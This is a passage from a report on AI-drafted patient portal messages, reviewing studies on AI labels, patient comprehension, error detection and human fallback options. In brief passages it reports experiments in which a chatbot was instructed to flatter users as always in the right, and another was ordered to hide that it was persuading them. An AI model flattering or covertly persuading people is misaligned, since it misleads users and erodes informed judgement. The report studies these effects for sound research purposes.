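One patient asked the assistant how much to worry about polyps in a pathology report. The researchers note that one polyp was benign but large enough to need continued monitoring. A patient who understood only that it was benign might rate the assistant highly and skip her next colonoscopy. Asking her "Do you need any more checks, and why?" would reveal the misunderstanding. Since the study, the vendor has begun to test the assistant on thousands of simulated conversations that another AI grades. These tests can find errors in the answers, but they can't show what real patients understand.

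### Whether readers notice the label

Many readers miss a short label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 German adults read a short text about nutrition. For 383 of them, the line "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." appeared directly below the text. Afterwards, only 159 of the 383 said that the text had named a source, and 135 (35 per cent) correctly named AI as the source.

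Patients might be more likely to notice the label in their own messages. They have more reason to pay attention than online panel members, and California requires the label at the beginning of a letter or email, not the end. The participants also rated the text and summarised it for a friend before the researchers asked about the source, so some may have noticed the label and forgotten it. Still, far more people missed this label than missed the one in Reis and colleagues' second experiment, so a label at the end of a message may often have no effect.

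Readers with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify AI as the source. Each extra year of education raised the odds by 14 per cent, so four extra years would raise them by about 70 per cent. Patients who already find medical text hardest may therefore overlook a small label. No known experiment has tested AI labels on portal replies with patients who have low health literacy or limited English. At the very least, a clinic that translates a message should also translate its label.

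People also often leave out the label when they pass information on. Of the 569 participants who wrote a summary for a friend, only 17 mentioned AI. A man who phones his daughter to tell her what the clinic wrote about his tablets will probably not mention the label, even if she fills his pill box.

### What readers take the label to mean

A reader who notices the label may still not know what the AI did. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tested labels on news articles with 40 people at a research campus. Some labels were a single line. Others described the AI's tasks, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Several participants found the single line ambiguous, and participants also missed the assurance of human oversight and the contact for errors. But six people expected readers to skip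 the detailed label, as they do cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short label that readers could open for more detail. (Even in a laboratory, with instructions to read the label, six of the 40 missed or skipped it at least once.)

Vague wording in a label leaves readers unsure what tool produced the text. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, a study of social media, people rated how certain they were about what tool had produced a post. Ratings averaged 5.67 with a clear AI label, 3.63 with an ambiguous one and 2.12 with none. The label that Duke's patients liked best used the phrase "automated tools", and these results are a reason to write "AI" instead.

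Patients often say that they understand AI labels. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, 84.2 per cent called a label for a medical AI device easy to understand, but this was a self-rating. Some patients doubt that others would understand the labels as well. A participant in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* compared AI labels to nutrition labels, which they thought many people don't fully understand. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, a few people preferred to hear the explanation from a clinician. These labels described whole AI products, so they held far more information than a line on a portal message would.

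No known study has asked patients who they think is responsible for a mistake in an AI-drafted reply. One patient might take "reviewed by Dr. Lee" to mean that Dr. Lee vouches for every sentence, and another might take it to mean that the software company is to blame if the dose is wrong. The words "drafted" and "reviewed" don't specify who is responsible, so a clinic that wants patients to know should state it directly, as in "Dr. Lee is responsible for this message."

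### How a label could change comprehension

No known study has tested whether labelling a portal reply changes how well patients understand it. König's participants rated the text as almost equally comprehensible with and without the AI label (5.61 and 5.66 out of 7), and an earlier experiment on medical advice found the same. But both studies measured only how clear the text felt to participants.

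A label might improve comprehension by making patients read more closely. Prajod and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that people with the one-line label looked at the page for about a fifth longer than people with the detailed one. The researchers think the short label made readers wonder about the AI's role without explaining it, so they searched the text. But the study did not test comprehension, and readers searching for signs of AI may not take in the content.

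A label could also make comprehension worse, if patients see "AI" and skim the rest or decide to wait for their next appointment. If ten patients in a hundred read more carefully and another ten stop reading, the average comprehension score might not change, even though the second group risks missing an instruction. A study would need to look at reading times and the number of very low scores, as well as the average.

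### Writing and scoring a comprehension check

A clinic can test its messages with a handful of questions. Suppose a patient asks about a thyroid test, and the clinic wants to compare two versions of the reply:

- **Version A:** "Your TSH is mildly elevated, which may reflect impaired absorption of levothyroxine due to concurrent calcium supplementation. No dosage adjustment is indicated. Administration should be separated by at least four hours, with repeat testing in six weeks. Seek emergency care for chest pain."
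- **Version B:** "Your thyroid test is slightly off, probably because calcium is blocking some of your levothyroxine. Keep taking the same dose. Take your calcium at least four hours after it. Have another blood test in six weeks. If you get chest pain, call 911."

Both versions contain the same advice and carry the same label: "AI drafted this message. Ana Ruiz, a registered nurse, read it before sending it and is responsible for it." Each patient sees one version, chosen at random, and answers the same questions.

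| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What should you do with your levothyroxine dose? | Keep it the same | Increase it |
| If you take levothyroxine at 7 a.m., when can you first take calcium? | 11 a.m. | 7 a.m. |
| When is your next blood test? | In six weeks | No test needed |
| What should you do if you get chest pain? | Call 911 | Send a portal message |
| Who or what wrote the first draft? | AI | The nurse |
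| Who read it before it was sent? | A nurse | A doctor, or nobody |
| Who is responsible for what it says? | The nurse | The AI company |

The first four questions test the content and the last three test the label. Each right answer earns one point. The clinic should report the two scores separately, because a patient who scores 4 out of 4 on content and 0 out of 3 on the label has a different problem from one who scores 1 out of 4 on content and 3 out of 3 on the label. It should also count dangerous answers separately, because someone who would increase the dose can still score 3 out of 4 on content.

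Most of the content questions ask what the patient would do, as in *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes* (2024), which used four such questions for each note. The calcium question is probably the most informative, since a patient can't answer it by copying "four hours" from the text. Questions that are too easy can hide a real difference. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, readers got 98.1 per cent of the questions right, so a clearer version could hardly have scored higher. Clinicians should agree in advance on which points matter, because they may not choose the same ones. Chan and colleagues had three medical reviewers each pick questions for the same ten texts, and their choices overlapped by only 41 per cent.

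Patients should have the message in front of them when they answer questions about its content, as they would at home. The clinic should then hide the message and ask about the label, to find out whether patients noticed it. Each question needs an "I'm not sure" option so that fewer people guess. Patients with limited English should get the questions in their own language, because otherwise a low score might only mean that they couldn't read the questions. The message itself should be in whatever language the clinic would normally send.

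To test the label instead of the wording, the clinic would send everyone version B and randomly leave the label off half the copies. The content questions and their answers would stay the same, so any difference in those scores beyond chance would come from the label. For patients without a label, the right answer to the last three questions would be "the message doesn't say".

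## Whether a label helps patients notice errors

If a clinician misses an error in a draft, the patient is the last person who can catch it before it does harm. For an AI label to help, it has to make her doubt the message, and she then has to check it, find the error and act differently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with wrong AI answers, calls these steps skepticism, verification and reliance. People can fail at any of them, for example by doubting a message and following it anyway. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured whether people had doubted or checked the answer first.

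### What a patient can check

Suppose a patient gets this reply: "You take 10 mg of lisinopril a day and have no drug allergies. Your potassium was 5.9 last week, which is fine. You can wait for your appointment in March."

| Part of the reply | What she can check | What she probably can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| "You take 10 mg of lisinopril a day" | The label on the bottle | Whether 10 mg is the right dose for her |
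| "You have no drug allergies" | Her own memory | Whether a rash years ago was an allergy |
| "Your potassium was 5.9" | The result in the portal | Whether 5.9 is dangerous |
| "You can wait for your appointment in March" | The date of the appointment | Whether it is safe to wait |

She could confirm every fact in the reply and still miss the dangerous error. A potassium level of 5.9 is high, lisinopril can raise it further, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. The portal may flag the result as high, which would give her a reason to ask about it, but only if she looked it up.

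*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, attributes this difficulty to a lack of training. Laypeople have not learned to weigh possible diagnoses against each other or to judge how reliable an AI's answer is in their own case, so they have little to check a recommendation against. Omissions are hard to spot for a similar reason. The woman with nausea whose AI draft failed to ask about pregnancy knows whether she might be pregnant but may not know that this is relevant to her nausea.

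### Errors that patients find in their records

Patients find errors in real care. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their clinicians' visit notes. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21 per cent had found something they thought was a mistake, not counting typing errors. Of the people who found mistakes, 42 per cent considered the worst one somewhat or very serious.

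The researchers classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. About 28 per cent involved a diagnosis, 24 per cent the patient's medical history, and 14 per cent medicines or allergies. Twenty-three patients found notes about somebody else, and 12 noticed a mix-up between left and right. Most of these mistakes concerned facts that patients know or can look up. One patient spotted an infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Another noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two lymph nodes with cancer while the full report listed three. The physician had read only the summary, and the treatment plan changed after the patient spoke up.

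The survey can't show what share of errors patients catch, because nobody counted the ones they missed or checked the reported ones against the record. Only 22 per cent of the people invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents had been reading their notes for at least a year, so the 21 per cent is not a rate per note. In a smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12 per cent) identified errors, but the researchers also could not find out how many errors the records contained.

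After adjusting for other differences, Bell and colleagues found that people with no education beyond high school were 43 per cent less likely to report a serious mistake in their records than people with a four-year degree. People who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40 per cent less likely to report one than English speakers. It seems unlikely that these groups' records were so much more accurate. In the German experiment on nutrition texts, less educated readers were also more likely to overlook the AI label. A clinic that relies on labels and attentive patients to catch errors may therefore protect these patients least.

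Visit notes are also easier for patients to check than portal replies. In *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes*, patients said they liked to confirm that a note matched their conversation with their doctor. A portal reply often contains advice the patient has never heard, so she has no conversation to compare it with.

But patients can catch errors that a draft repeats from their medical record, which clinicians are badly placed to see. If the record lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last year, the draft may list it too. A clinician who checks the draft against the record will find that they agree, and the patient may be the only person who knows that the drug was stopped.

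### Trust in inaccurate AI advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how people react to less accurate medical advice. They took 150 patient questions and physicians' answers from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3, an older model than those in the portal pilots, answer the same questions. The researchers had four physicians judge whether each AI answer was accurate, rather than planting errors. A "yes" earned three points, a "maybe" two and a "no" one. The 56 per cent of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the rest as low accuracy.

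The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 physicians' answers. They recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments, and showed each person ten questions with one answer to each.

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right for 50 per cent of doctors' answers, 53 per cent of high-accuracy AI answers and 50 per cent of low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

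In the second, people did not know who had written the answers. They imagined they had asked their own doctor the question, then rated the answer and said what they would do next. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| Measure | Physicians' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
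| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the physicians' answers. The next steps they said they would take did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. They trusted low-accuracy AI answers slightly less than high-accuracy ones and were slightly keener to look for more information, but the differences were small, and most people would apparently have followed the low-accuracy advice.

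Shekar and colleagues describe this advice as potentially harmful, but the physicians rated its accuracy, not its potential for harm. An answer with three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" counted as low accuracy even though no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also knew they were rating AI. Six other physicians who rated AI and physicians' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower. Some answers may therefore have been classed as low accuracy because the physicians were harsher on AI. If so, the people who trusted those answers were less mistaken than the paper's title suggests.

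The third experiment added labels. People read at the start that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who wrote them. The labels mostly made little difference, but people found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy under the doctor label than under either label that mentioned AI. For low-accuracy AI answers, the label had no significant effect on trust.

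If these results hold, mentioning AI lowers trust in good answers and leaves trust in bad ones unchanged, which is the opposite of what a safety label should do. But the evidence is weak. Only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the low-accuracy answers. The researchers also tested the label's effect on each kind of answer separately, which doesn't establish that the effects differed.

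### What labels do to influence

People can trust an AI less and still be swayed by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The setting was not clinical, and nobody received medical advice.

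One group saw no label. A second saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group's banner identified the chatbot as AI and warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic AI label changed none of the measured perceptions. The two more explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also made people rate it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither warning significantly changed how much people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

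The gap between trust and influence may be smaller than the paper's title implies. Under the two warnings, people's belief that they had been right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the smallest drop in trust. The confidence intervals included both zero and drops of about 0.2. The warnings may therefore have made people slightly less susceptible to the flattery, but a large effect is unlikely.

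The basic label may have failed because anyone typing to a chatbot probably already knows that it is one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) checked this in an experiment where 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. At least 98 per cent of each group knew they had been talking to AI, including the group without a label. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the basic label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, whose label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

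A patient who reads a reply under her doctor's name is in a different position, because she would learn something new from an AI label. The closest test of this used written messages about public policies. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message with an AI label, a human label or no label. Of those who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far the message persuaded people or how accurate they thought it was. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that UK adults judged labelled content less accurate, though the label had limited effects otherwise.

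Medical advice may be different, since an AI label made people less willing to follow it in Reis and colleagues' second experiment, although that advice was sound. The detailed disclosure in the policy experiment also made people resist the chatbot's whole argument, but the researchers did not test whether it helped people tell the good points from the bad ones.

### Labels on wrong health advice

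No known experiment has planted errors in portal replies and randomly varied whether patients saw an AI label. One obstacle is the ethics of knowingly circulating misinformation, which led König and colleagues to use only accurate nutrition texts in their label experiment. They note that a label might lower trust more when the text is poor, but their experiment could not test this.

Studies give little reason to expect general warnings to help much. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues with medical students who used ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much the students followed its advice, compared with no warning. If people with some medical training ignore this warning, patients may well ignore it too.

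Longer warnings have a clearer effect on trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below the chat. The others first read a series of cards describing particular risks, each with an example of a problematic answer. On a five-point scale, trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 with the single line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI's risks in general.

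The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI, but confidence did not rise significantly. The cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI, while people who knew less lost more trust without becoming surer of when to use it. Confidence is also a poor measure of the ability to judge an answer, and the experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether the people who trusted AI less would have caught more errors.

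### Cues that differ between messages

Suppose a man gets two replies in one week, both beginning with "AI drafted this message." One gives the right dose of his gout tablets, and the other gives the wrong dose of his blood thinner. The label may lead him to doubt both replies or neither, but it gives him no reason to doubt the second more than the first. To tell which one is wrong, he needs information that differs between the two messages.

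A source is one such cue. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that citations and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. For the man on the blood thinner, the most useful source is probably a link to his own prescription, because he can compare two numbers without medical training. A link to a journal article might only impress him. Even the physicians in Chanda's experiment were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

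**Marked uncertainty** is another, but the way the AI expresses it matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an earlier experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement that there was uncertainty worked less well. In their own experiment, 192 US adults with a degree but no medical job each answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. The AI was wrong on four of them. Participants could open links in the AI's answers or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty marks, and the other three saw different kinds:

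- A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers, but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.
- Scores for each step of the AI's reasoning led people to check less. They opened links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without marks, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent.
- Colouring individual words by uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often, 73 per cent of the time compared with 67 per cent without marks.

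None of the three made people's final answers significantly more accurate. The researchers think this may be partly because the questions were hard and because AI models are often confident when they are wrong. People may also have assumed the uncoloured words were safe, and clinicians reading marked drafts could do the same.

Marking uncertainty for patients also fits poorly with clinician review. If a draft marks a dose as uncertain, the clinician should resolve the uncertainty before sending the reply rather than leave it to the patient, who knows less. When no clinician reviews the message, nobody can resolve it before the patient reads it, but a clinic might do better to hold back a message that contains an uncertain dose.

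A third option is to list **facts to confirm**. A reply about an antibiotic could end: "This advice assumes that you are not allergic to penicillin, are not pregnant and no longer take warfarin. If any of this is wrong, do not start the tablets. Reply here first." The patient can then see which facts matter, including ones she might not have thought to mention, and has to check only things she is likely to know. She could also catch errors copied from her record into the draft.

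No known study has tested such a list of facts in portal messages. The nearest support is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review. Descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. A list of facts is similarly specific, but it would need to be short, and somebody would have to choose the right facts. If the model writes the list, it may leave out the same fact it overlooked in the advice.

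### The case for a general warning

A warning can be useful even if it doesn't single out the wrong message, because some checks are quick enough for a patient to do every time. If a label prompts the man on the blood thinner to compare every dose with his prescription, he will catch the wrong one, even though the reply about his gout tablets carried the same label.

Some evidence supports the idea that a label helps patients notice errors. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Xue and colleagues with 1,393 people. A label that prompted them to think about accuracy encouraged them to verify health claims and made them less willing to share false ones. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people distinguished an expert's advice from an AI's most clearly when the advice carried an AI label,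 which suggests that the label made them read more closely. But they were rating how readable and risky the advice seemed, not looking for errors.

People may also check AI answers without being prompted. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, many participants said they verified answers because they knew AI could be wrong. Those who saw no uncertainty marks could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, agreeing with the AI about 83 per cent of the time when it was right and about half the time when it was wrong. But they accepted those wrong answers even though they had links and a search tool available. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only 50 per cent of the questions right.

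The wording probably matters too. The health misinformation review distinguishes a label that gives a text's origin from a warning to consider whether the text is accurate. "AI drafted this message" gives only the origin, so the patient has to work out for herself that she should check something. A clinic that wants her to check could ask directly, "Please make sure the medicines and doses in this message match your bottles." The same request would make sense on a reply that a nurse wrote alone, since nurses also make mistakes.

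Patients may stop doing these checks after a few months of correct messages. A successful check can also reassure them too much. If the reply about potassium asked the patient to check her medicines, she would find that her bottle does say 10 mg of lisinopril and might then feel safer waiting until March.

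## Offering patients a way to reach a person

The woman told that her potassium level of 5.9 is "fine" can't judge whether it is safe to wait until March, but someone at her clinic can. Giving her a way to reach a person helps only if she uses it, someone answers in time, and that person can correct the advice. California requires contact instructions on unreviewed health messages, which tell her how to reach someone but don't guarantee that these conditions are met.

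### Four forms of fallback

| Form | What the patient must notice | What she must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone number | A reason for doubt, and the number | Call, wait and explain the message | Long queue, or another AI answers |
| Reply to a named clinician | A reason for doubt, and that replies reach a person | Write back and wait | Slow answer or none |
| Button that hands over a chat | A reason for doubt, and the button | Press it and stay in the chat | Nobody on duty |
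| Automatic escalation of urgent symptoms | Nothing | Mention the symptom, and pick up when a nurse calls | The software misses the symptom, or the patient leaves it out |

A telephone number suits urgent questions. In one study covered by *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Surgical Care*, a systematic review, patients preferred to call the clinic about serious problems. But callers often fail to get through. At Tampa General, a seven-hospital health system in Florida, callers abandoned about 40,000 calls a month before it introduced an AI voice agent, according to *Tampa General’s Arnold Says Voice Agent Hitting Right Notes* (2026). The agent now answers every incoming call. At a hospital with such a system, a patient who phones because she doubts an AI message will first reach another AI. That may still be better than a long wait, as long as the agent transfers her to a person when she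 asks.

Replying in the portal takes less effort, and the clinician can see the original message and the patient's record. The main drawback is the wait for a reply. In the New York audit logs, only a fifth of incoming messages got any reply, though some of the others, such as thank-you notes, presumably didn't need one.

When a patient replies through the portal, the AI can also draft the response. In a system like New York's, a patient who wrote "Are you sure I can wait?" would trigger a new draft. If the first draft was wrong because of an outdated entry in her record, the new one might repeat the mistake, and a hurried clinician might take that as confirmation. No known study has examined this problem. A health system could avoid it by switching off drafting when a patient questions an AI-drafted message.

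A handover button would suit a chat tool such as UC San Diego's assistant for test results. It can pass the whole conversation to a nurse, so the patient doesn't have to repeat anything. If no nurse is on duty, the screen should show when one will be back and what to do if the problem is urgent.

Automatic escalation can help a patient who doesn't know she needs help. For example, the software could alert a nurse whenever a patient on chemotherapy mentions a fever. But if it checked only for symptoms, it would miss the woman with high potassium, who may have none. It would also miss a wrong dose in an answer to a routine question about refills. More sensitive software would raise more false alarms, and nurses who get fifty a day may start to skim them.

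Contact details belong in the message itself. In another study in the surgical review, misplacing the instructions was one of the main reasons patients did not use a chatbot.

### What the public wants

Most Americans who accept AI in their care want a person to check its work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports further results from Pew's June survey, which also asked about disclosure. Pew asked whether people were open to AI doing each of eight healthcare tasks, either alone or with a final human review. For translation, 52 per cent were open to AI with a review and 26 per cent to AI alone, while 12 per cent wanted no AI. About half or more were open to AI analysing or explaining scans and lab results if a human reviewed its work. For decisions on insurance claims, 46 per cent wanted no AI and only 5 per cent accepted AI alone.

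None of the survey's options describes an unreviewed message with a nurse's number underneath. People who want a human to make the final decision might be content to contact one afterwards, or they might consider this a poor substitute because they would have to spot any problem themselves. The survey therefore supports clinician review more directly than it supports providing a number to call.

According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a news summary, 60 per cent of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. Forty-three per cent of higher-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22 per cent of lower-income adults. If discomfort with AI leads patients to seek a person, lower-income patients may more often need a way to reach one. A phone line open only in office hours would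 serve them badly if they can't make private calls at work.

Gleeson (2026) reported in *53% of US adults feel they have no say* that 53 per cent of adults in the same survey felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare. Being able to reach a person gives patients some control over what happens after a particular message, but not over whether the clinic uses AI. Some patients may also distrust the person who answers, since only 26 per cent had high confidence in how doctors handle AI and 25 per cent had little or none.

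### Why "see a professional" is not a fallback

AI answers to health questions often end with advice to see a professional, and a health system might be tempted to rely on that advice as a fallback. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is. They wrote 19 cases, nearly all about mental health conditions, each in three versions worded as if by a clinician, a caregiver and a patient. They then asked 41 models five questions about each version, repeating each question three times. Of the 35,055 answers, 85 per cent recommended consulting a professional. The share was 95 per cent when the question seemed to come from a patient or caregiver, and 66 per cent when it seemed to come from a clinician.

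Another language model did the counting, and the 85 per cent may be too high. In a check of 200 answers, the model found the recommendation in 85 per cent, while human coders found it in 74 per cent. The coders agreed with each other on only 77 per cent of the answers, so what counts as a referral is often unclear.

Explicit statements that the AI is not a doctor have become much rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from 2022 to 2025 on 500 common patient questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for 2022 to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Disclaimers were especially rare in answers about medication safety and drug interactions,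 at 2.5 per cent across all years and models.

The two audits are compatible because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a physician as a disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues counted disclaimers separately and found them in 11 per cent of answers. Models varied widely. Twenty-one included a disclaimer in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91 per cent. The rates also depend heavily on the questions and the method of counting. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7 per cent of mental health answers, whereas Flathers and colleagues found them in 12 per cent of answers to patients.

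Disclaimers and referrals don't put patients in touch with a person. In a portal reply, "please consult your healthcare provider" sends the patient back to the provider she has just written to. It doesn't specify whom to contact or how soon, and nobody at the clinic finds out that she needed help.

Some people turn to AI because seeing a professional is difficult. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works up to 70 hours a week and uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor. If the chatbot only advises her to see a doctor, she still has to decide whether to take the time off. PBS also reports that younger and lower-income adults have used AI to fill gaps in care. Still, in a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, about eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with about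 three in ten who had used AI tools.

The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends a clear escalation route for patient messages. A clinic could replace the standard referral with "If the rash spreads, press here and a nurse will answer within an hour", as long as it can meet that response time.

### Handovers in live systems

Some of the most detailed figures on handovers to a person come from Hippocratic AI, which supplies voice agents that talk to patients by phone about appointments, test results and preparation for procedures. In the company's own account, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) count a call as escalated if it requires an immediate transfer to a human or a review within 24 hours. Between June and August 2025, escalations fell from 340 to 77 per 10,000 connected calls,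 and immediate transfers from 122 to 26.

The company attributes the drop to fewer unnecessary escalations and reports that errors also became less common. That may be right, but the escalation rate would also fall if the software became worse at noticing patients in trouble. The company reports an error rate of 0.07 per cent for the component that handles escalation and classes all the errors as harmless. If this is a share of all calls, it means 7 errors per 10,000, which is not negligible compared with 77 escalations. Independent clinicians could check a sample of calls that never reached a person.

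WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, uses the company's agent under the name Ana. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, fewer than 3 per cent of patients refused to engage with Ana in the primary care call centres. That figure doesn't measure how many patients doubted something Ana told them and wanted to ask a person. Patients also had a poor alternative, since the call centres had previously covered only half of WellSpan's primary care practices and patients faced long waits.

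WellSpan used nurses as well as patients to catch problems with Ana's calls. PSQH's *Why Your AI Should Be Talking to Patients You Don’t See* reports that a nurse was on the line for the first 100 calls, and that WellSpan planned for a nurse to review each of the next thousand within a few hours. A later review can catch errors that the patient missed, but the patient may already have acted on them. In July, WellSpan (2026) announced plans to widen Ana's role, which ranges from scheduling to follow-up after hospital discharge and check-ins on chronic diseases. Calls about recent illness will probably need a person more often than calls about appointments, so escalation rates from one mix of calls may not apply to another.

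Health systems should also distinguish between offering patients a person and connecting them to one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test of a conversational assistant that can pass users to human agents, apparently for customer support. A redesigned version offered a person in 2.49 per cent of replies, compared with 9.56 per cent for the old one, but the handoff rates were almost the same (8.20 and 8.56 per cent). A team that tracked only offers would have thought that far fewer users were reaching a person. The similar handoff rates don't show that the users who most needed a person got one.

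Closer supervision is possible in a small study. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AI before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The physician could stop the chat if the patient asked, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, or if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others or potential clinical harm, but never had to. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors the physician had noticed, so the patient didn't have to spot them.

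Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but every chat was supervised, so the study can't show whether supervision contributed to the improvement. The clinic also excluded people with mental health complaints and those who needed emergency care, who might have been more likely to need an intervention. Few clinics could afford to have a physician supervise every chat.

No known deployment has published how long patients waited for a person after a handover, how many gave up waiting, or whether the handover changed their trust in the AI's advice or how they acted on it.

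### Whether an unused fallback makes people less careful

Offering patients a way to reach a person could do harm even when they don't use it. Suppose a chat ends with "A nurse is available if you have questions", and the patient has none. The patient may assume a nurse has been following the conversation and skip a check she would otherwise have made.

No known experiment has tested whether offering people a way to reach a person changes how carefully they check a health message. There is some reason to worry that the offer would reduce checking, because other additions meant to help have done so. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, for example, step-by-step uncertainty scores reduced checking.

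*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on a related question, found an effect in the other direction. Having the AI sometimes decline to give advice made non-experts less likely to accept the advice it did give, apparently whether their own first answer had been right or wrong. Experts remained willing to accept advice when the AI sometimes declined, but experts who received advice on every question became less receptive over time.

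Most patients are not medical experts. If the finding applies to them, a chatbot that hands some questions to a nurse could make them warier of its other answers, including the correct ones. But a standing offer to put patients in touch with a person may not have this effect, because it doesn't show that the AI has reached its limits.

Offering patients a way to reach a person could catch some errors and still leave patients worse off overall. Suppose 100 patients receive a message with a wrong dose. Without the offer, 20 find the mistake by comparing the dose with their bottle. With the offer, only 12 find it that way, and 5 others find it by asking the nurse. The clinic would record five errors caught through the offer, even though the number of patients who found the mistake fell from 20 to 17.

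More specific wording might reduce this risk. For example, a message could say, "No clinician has read this message. Call the nurse before you change any dose." This gives the patient a reason to call and specifies when to do it. Nobody has tested whether it works better than a general offer of help.

### What a fallback costs in staff time

If a clinic sent 2,000 messages a week, patients used the fallback for 3 per cent of them, and each contact took six minutes, staff would spend six hours a week on 60 contacts. Hippocratic AI's escalation rate of 0.77 per cent would mean about 15 contacts and an hour and a half of staff time, while the other assistant's handoff rate of 8.20 per cent would mean 164 contacts and more than 16 hours. Neither rate comes from portal messages, so a clinic would need to measure its own.

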